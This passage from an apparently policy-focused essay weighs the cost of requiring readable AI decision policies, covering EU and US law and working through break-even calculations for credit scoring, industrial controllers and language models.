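Such a test can be small if readability makes a large difference. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, distinguishing a detection rate of 30% from one of 80% takes about 16 attempts per policy. Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 400, which is more than most teams of professional auditors could manage.

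## Whether the cost is low enough to require readable forms

Nobody has yet measured how many faults auditors find in readable policies compared with opaque ones, so lawmakers have had to write AI rules without that comparison. The European and American rules described here call for explanations, documents, incident reports and audits, but don't require the policy itself to be readable. A company can supply all four for a neural network that nobody can read.

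### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's online text, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it (deployers) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight, but has to supply information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an introductory note on the law's purpose, links these duties to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. *Article 13* does not specify a type of model, so a bank could comply while using a neural network if it came with good instructions.

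The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the right may therefore have limited practical effect.

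The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scores and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. However, that article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right it grants before then.

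Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a company complies if it follows an official harmonised standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for AI systems, on quality management. A later standard could specify how readable a system has to be, so a readability requirement could enter European law without a new vote on the Act.

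The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies, and the Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted its right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet judged her a poor risk. The firm told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, but the score it showed her indicated very good credit. An expert for the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose its formula, the value it gave each fact, and a year of other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own.

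The CJEU held instead that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The model's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The court added that it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

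An opaque model can meet this test. A lender using the three-sign loan score from earlier refuses anyone with two points, so it could tell an applicant with a missed payment and high debts that she would have received the loan if she had had only one of these problems. A lender using a neural network could make the same kind of statement after running the network again with one input changed. The statement would be exactly true for that applicant, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from it about the rest of the policy.

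The words "actually applied" may still exclude some after-the-fact explanations. If a firm explains its network using a simpler model that disagrees with the network in 10% of cases, some customers will receive an explanation of a procedure the firm never used. The judgment doesn't discuss such models, but they seem unlikely to satisfy it.

### What American rules ask for

Regulation B requires American lenders who refuse credit to tell the applicant the specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a circular on how this applies to complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position is that a creditor can't excuse a violation by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

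The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It also withdrew a later circular about the same notices (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). But NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the bureau didn't question the content of any document it withdrew. The duty to give reasons comes from the regulation, so it still applies without the circulars.

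The CFPB then amended the regulation itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three changes, none of which concerns the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for its unequal results even if nobody intended them. This affects what an auditor might look for, and it leaves lenders with one less federal reason to search among equally accurate policies for a fairer one.

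Banks also have guidance on managing model risk, which three federal agencies rewrote in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of complex models. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. The guidance is not enforceable, so a bank will face no criticism merely for ignoring it.

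The guidance leaves out both the simplest and the most opaque systems. It excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it doesn't cover a hand-written list of rules, though it presumably covers a score that a program fitted to loan records. The previous definition, from 2011, didn't expressly exclude such processes, according to Management Solutions' *SR26-2 revised guide on MRM*. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which leaves banks to choose their own controls for language models. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the OCC and the other two agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. The bulletin also rescinds 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

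Three state laws regulate the documents and conduct of the developers of the largest AI models, but none restricts the form of the models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the news site The Paypers (2026), requires developers to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

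### What laboratories do

No major laboratory appears to have promised that its main models will take a readable form. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to what a model can do in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's sparse language models are a tool for studying frontier models, and its researchers don't expect them to replace those models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that he wants methods for inspecting opaque models to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic's studies of neurons are a step toward that goal.

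Google runs AlphaEvolve's readable scheduling rule in its data centres, but the rule also performed better than deep reinforcement learning. Its use therefore shows that a laboratory will choose a readable policy when doing so sacrifices no performance, but not that it would accept worse performance for readability.

### A break-even calculation

Whether to accept a loss depends on what reading the policy is worth. Suppose a policy is worth 100. There is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw, and the flaw would lose 200. Reading the policy catches half of such flaws, and repairs are free. The audit is then worth

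0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5

The owner gains 5 from the readable form but gives up 2 if it lowers performance by 2%, or 10 if it lowers performance by 10%.

| Policy | Value without flaws | Expected loss from flaws | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Readable, 2% worse | 98 | 5 | 93 |
| Readable, 10% worse | 90 | 5 | 85 |

In general, a readable policy is worth choosing if the share of value it gives up is below

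q × s × L / V

where q is the chance of a hidden flaw, s the share of flaws that reading catches, L the loss from a flaw and V the value of the policy. With the numbers above, the limit is 5%.

These percentages are shares of the policy's value, but the normalised cost in most experiments is a share of the network's lead over random play. The two are equal only if random decisions are worth nothing. If the network's policy is worth 100 and random decisions would lose 50, the network's lead is 150, and a normalised cost of 0.02 is a loss of 3, or 3% of the policy's value.

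The owner can usually estimate V and can measure the performance cost by training both kinds of policy. The other three inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody has counted the hidden flaws in working policies, so there is no such count from which to estimate q. Measuring s would take an experiment with planted faults. L depends on rare events and on how long a flaw goes unnoticed. The table shows how much the limit changes when only q and s change.

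| Chance of a hidden flaw | Reading catches 10% | Catches 50% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 36% |

A 2% performance loss is too large in four of the nine cells and acceptable in the other five, so whether readability is worth that loss depends on the values assumed for q and s.

The simple formula also overstates the value of the readable policy in three ways. First, it assumes that nobody could find the flaws without reading the policy. If tests and interpretability tools would catch 30% of the flaws in the opaque policy, reading adds only 20 percentage points, and the audit is worth 2 instead of 5. Second, it leaves out the auditors' wages. Third, it assumes that both policies are equally likely to be flawed, but copying a network can introduce new flaws. If the readable policy has an 8% chance of a flaw and the opaque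 one 5%, the expected losses are 8 and 10, so the readable form again saves only 2.

Still, the formula may understate the benefit. Readers can find possible improvements to a policy as well as faults, and engineers can repair readable code more cheaply for as long as it is in use.

### Requiring a readable form

The most direct option is a law that requires a specific readable form. For example, it might require lenders to decide on loans using only a points score with at most ten items. An inspector could check compliance in minutes, and companies would know in advance what to build. Such a law would also give researchers more reason to build good readable models.

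Part of the case for a law is that the owner of a policy may not bear all the harm from its mistakes. If 160 of the 200 in the example falls on customers or bystanders, the audit is worth only 1 to the owner, who would refuse to give up 2 for it even though everyone together would gain 3.

The main argument against requiring readable forms is the loss of accuracy. A less accurate policy also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a known flaw. In the made-up drug trial described earlier, a tree with one question produced five fewer recoveries per 1,000 patients than a tree with two levels. A law that allowed only one question would cause that loss every year, in every hospital, whether or not the larger tree had a hidden flaw.

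A company could also obey the words of the law but defeat its purpose. If the law requires source code or if-else rules, the company can rewrite its network as either one. If the law limits the number of branches, the company can submit a four-line rule list that tests a "stability index" calculated by an opaque model.

Lawmakers could close these gaps by limiting size and requiring every input to have a plain meaning, but size is a poor measure of readability. A test with people might work better. The regulator would give a sample of qualified readers the policy and some new cases, and approve the policy only if most of them could predict its decisions. This test would still be incomplete, because people who can predict a model well don't always notice its mistakes.

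Readable policies can also make gaming easier. If applicants know that a lender refuses people whose debts exceed half their annual income, someone at 51% can move a small loan into a relative's name and qualify without lowering the risk of default. Some responses to a known rule, such as paying off the debt, do lower that risk, so a rule based on causes of default is less vulnerable to gaming than one based on loose correlations. A regulator can also read a policy without publishing it.

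Readable policies can also expose trade secrets. A competitor could copy a five-item score in a minute, so a company that spent years finding it may earn little from it. The CJEU has ruled in a similar situation that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically deny the customer access whenever a secret is involved. An audit law could use the same arrangement.

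Keeping the model opaque doesn't fully protect a company against gaming or copying, because what-if explanations disclose the policy's thresholds one case at a time. A score with three yes-or-no items has only eight possible cases, so a handful of customers who compared their explanations could work out the whole rule.

### Readable unless a measured gap justifies otherwise

A more flexible law would make the readable form the default and let an owner depart from it by showing how much worse the readable form would perform. Rudin discusses two versions in the paper where she calls the trade-off a myth. In one, nobody may use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. In the weaker one, anyone who introduces an opaque model must report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

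This approach doesn't require lawmakers to know the performance gap between readable and opaque forms beforehand, and it would produce measurements that are now missing. If a thousand lenders had to report the gap on their own data, researchers would soon know much more about when it is large. The break-even formula could determine how large the gap must be to justify an opaque form, with a larger gap required for policies with more dangerous flaws.

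The owner would have a reason to measure the performance loss badly. On the small frozen lake, an engineer who used only VIPER would report about eight times the necessary loss, and a regulator who saw only that figure might grant an exemption that the task doesn't justify. Requiring several training methods would help. Letting outside teams compete to build the readable model would help more, but they may need personal records, which are hard to share.

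The opaque models used for comparison also keep changing. A readable loan model that nearly matched the best opaque one three years ago may be well behind the new foundation models for tables. The law would have to specify whether the lender may switch to the opaque model as soon as the readable one falls behind or must wait for the next review. Frequent reviews track the evidence more closely but make it harder to plan.

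### Readable rules around an opaque model

The third option keeps the network in charge most of the time and gives a short set of rules the power to overrule it. In the heated house, a network could control the boiler subject to two rules:

```
if the room is above 25 °C: heating off
if the pipes are below 3 °C: heating on
otherwise: do what the network chooses
```

An inspector can check those lines without understanding the network. They reduce performance only when they overrule a good decision, which may be rare.

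Suppose that in the break-even example such rules prevent 30% of the losses from flaws and lower performance by 0.5%. They are worth 3 − 0.5, or 2.5. The readable policy that is 2% worse is worth 5 − 2, or 3, so it is slightly better. If the only readable policy available is 10% worse, the rules are clearly the better choice.

But people can only write rules against dangers they have thought of. Before researchers read the Pong tree, nobody would have written a rule against watching the wrong paddle. The rules also depend on their inputs, which may come from an opaque detector. And two rules that are safe separately can conflict, as these would if the pipes froze while a sunny room reached 26 °C.

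### Explaining after the fact

The last option, in which the owner uses any model and explains its decisions to the people affected, is close to current European law. This leaves performance unchanged and gives refused customers what they usually want, a reason they can dispute or act on. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a right to an explanation in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions by obscure algorithms if they don't know why those decisions were made.

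Explaining decisions one at a time is a weak way to find flaws in the whole policy. Each customer sees only their own case and will not complain about a mistake in their favour. In the Austrian case, the customer could see that something was wrong only because she was refused for poor credit when her score indicated very good credit. A false explanation that agreed with the refusal would have been much harder to detect, so somebody with access to the model has to check the explanations.

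### A credit score

Credit is the strongest of the three cases here for making readable models the default. The inputs have plain names, each decision takes one step, and lenders must already give reasons. A lender can also fit a readable model and an unreadable one to the same records and compare their profits.

The lender from earlier handles a million applications a year and earns 50 cents less on each with a readable model, so it loses $500,000 a year by using one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the opaque model has a 5% chance each year of wrongly refusing 10,000 good borrowers, and that reading catches half of such flaws. If that happened, the lender would lose $100 in profit on each refusal, or $1 million in total. If each refused borrower lost $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, the borrowers would lose $20 million in total.

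| Whose losses count | Loss from the flaw | Value of the audit | Cost of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | $1 million | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| The lender's and the borrowers' | $21 million | $525,000 | $500,000 |

The lender would never choose the readable model with these numbers, but a regulator who counted everyone's losses might, because it comes out $25,000 ahead. However, the $500,000 leaves out borrowers' losses. If the readable model earns less because it refuses more people who would have repaid, those people lose too, and the $25,000 advantage disappears.

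With a result this close, a law prescribing the form of every lender's model would be hard to defend. It seems more reasonable to require lenders to measure the performance gap between readable and opaque models and to justify using an opaque one. Trained auditors would read the models, since the evidence gives little reason to expect loan officers to catch errors just because they can see the formula.

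### An industrial controller

The performance loss from requiring readability varies far more for controllers that make decisions in sequence, such as those in factories or power plants. For the robot on a hillside, using a five-node tree lowered the probability of success by only 0.001. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, one tree's return was 44% below the network's, so no single rule about form would suit both tasks.

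European law treats the public and operators differently. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded, Issue 15* notes that the public has no right to an explanation under Article 86 when the system is a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The operator still receives the instructions Article 13 requires, once the high-risk duties apply. This division makes some sense, since a power cut affects a whole town and its residents gain little from individual explanations.

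Suppose a controller saves a plant $1 million a year, and a readable version saves $30,000 (3%) less. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flaw that destroys $5 million of machinery, and reading the controller catches 40% of such flaws. Reading then prevents an expected $40,000 of damage a year, so the readable version is worth using. But the plant can also describe its safe temperatures and pressures to a solver, which can check the opaque controller. If the solver catches 30% of the flaws and reading catches only another 10%, reading prevents an additional $10,000 of damage a year, which is less than the $30,000 the plant gives up for the readable version.

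Solvers struggle with large networks, so the better compromise may be a tree that is too large to read but easy for a solver to check, along with a few readable rules that shut down the machine in an emergency. The owner of a controller is also unusually well placed to measure rather than guess, because engineers can insert faults in a simulated plant, ask colleagues to find them, and count how many they find without endangering anyone.

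### A general language model

Requiring a readable form would amount to banning general language models. No readable model comes close to their abilities, so the performance loss would be close to 100%. Even small sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

By the break-even formula, if the chance of a flaw is 5% and an audit catches half of flaws, a flaw would have to cause a loss of 4,000, or 40 times the value of the model, to justify such a loss of performance. Some people fear losses on that scale from advanced AI. But the opaque model would then be worth 100 − 0.05 × 4,000, or −100. A readable model that was useless at its task would also be worth −100, because half of its flaws would remain. Not deploying either one is worth 0. A danger great enough to justify giving up this much performance for a readable form would therefore also justify not deploying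 the model at all.

This could change if researchers learn to read ordinary networks. If auditors could reliably find flaws using descriptions of neurons, developers would not have to give up performance, and a law could require the audit without regulating the model's form.

For now, the readable part of an AI system's policy has to be in the software around the model. A company can give an AI agent fixed permissions, such as a rule that a person must approve any payment above $500, and an auditor can check that rule in the code. The company can't write a similar rule against bad advice, because no short list of conditions separates bad advice from good.

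A regulator can also apply the requirement to a decision instead of to the model behind it. A lender might want a language model to judge loan applications because it can read letters and bank statements. The regulator could let the lender use the model to propose a points score, but require people to check the score and bar the model from deciding individual applications. The lender would lose any information in the letters that the score doesn't cover. It could measure that loss on past loans before deciding whether to ask for an exemption.
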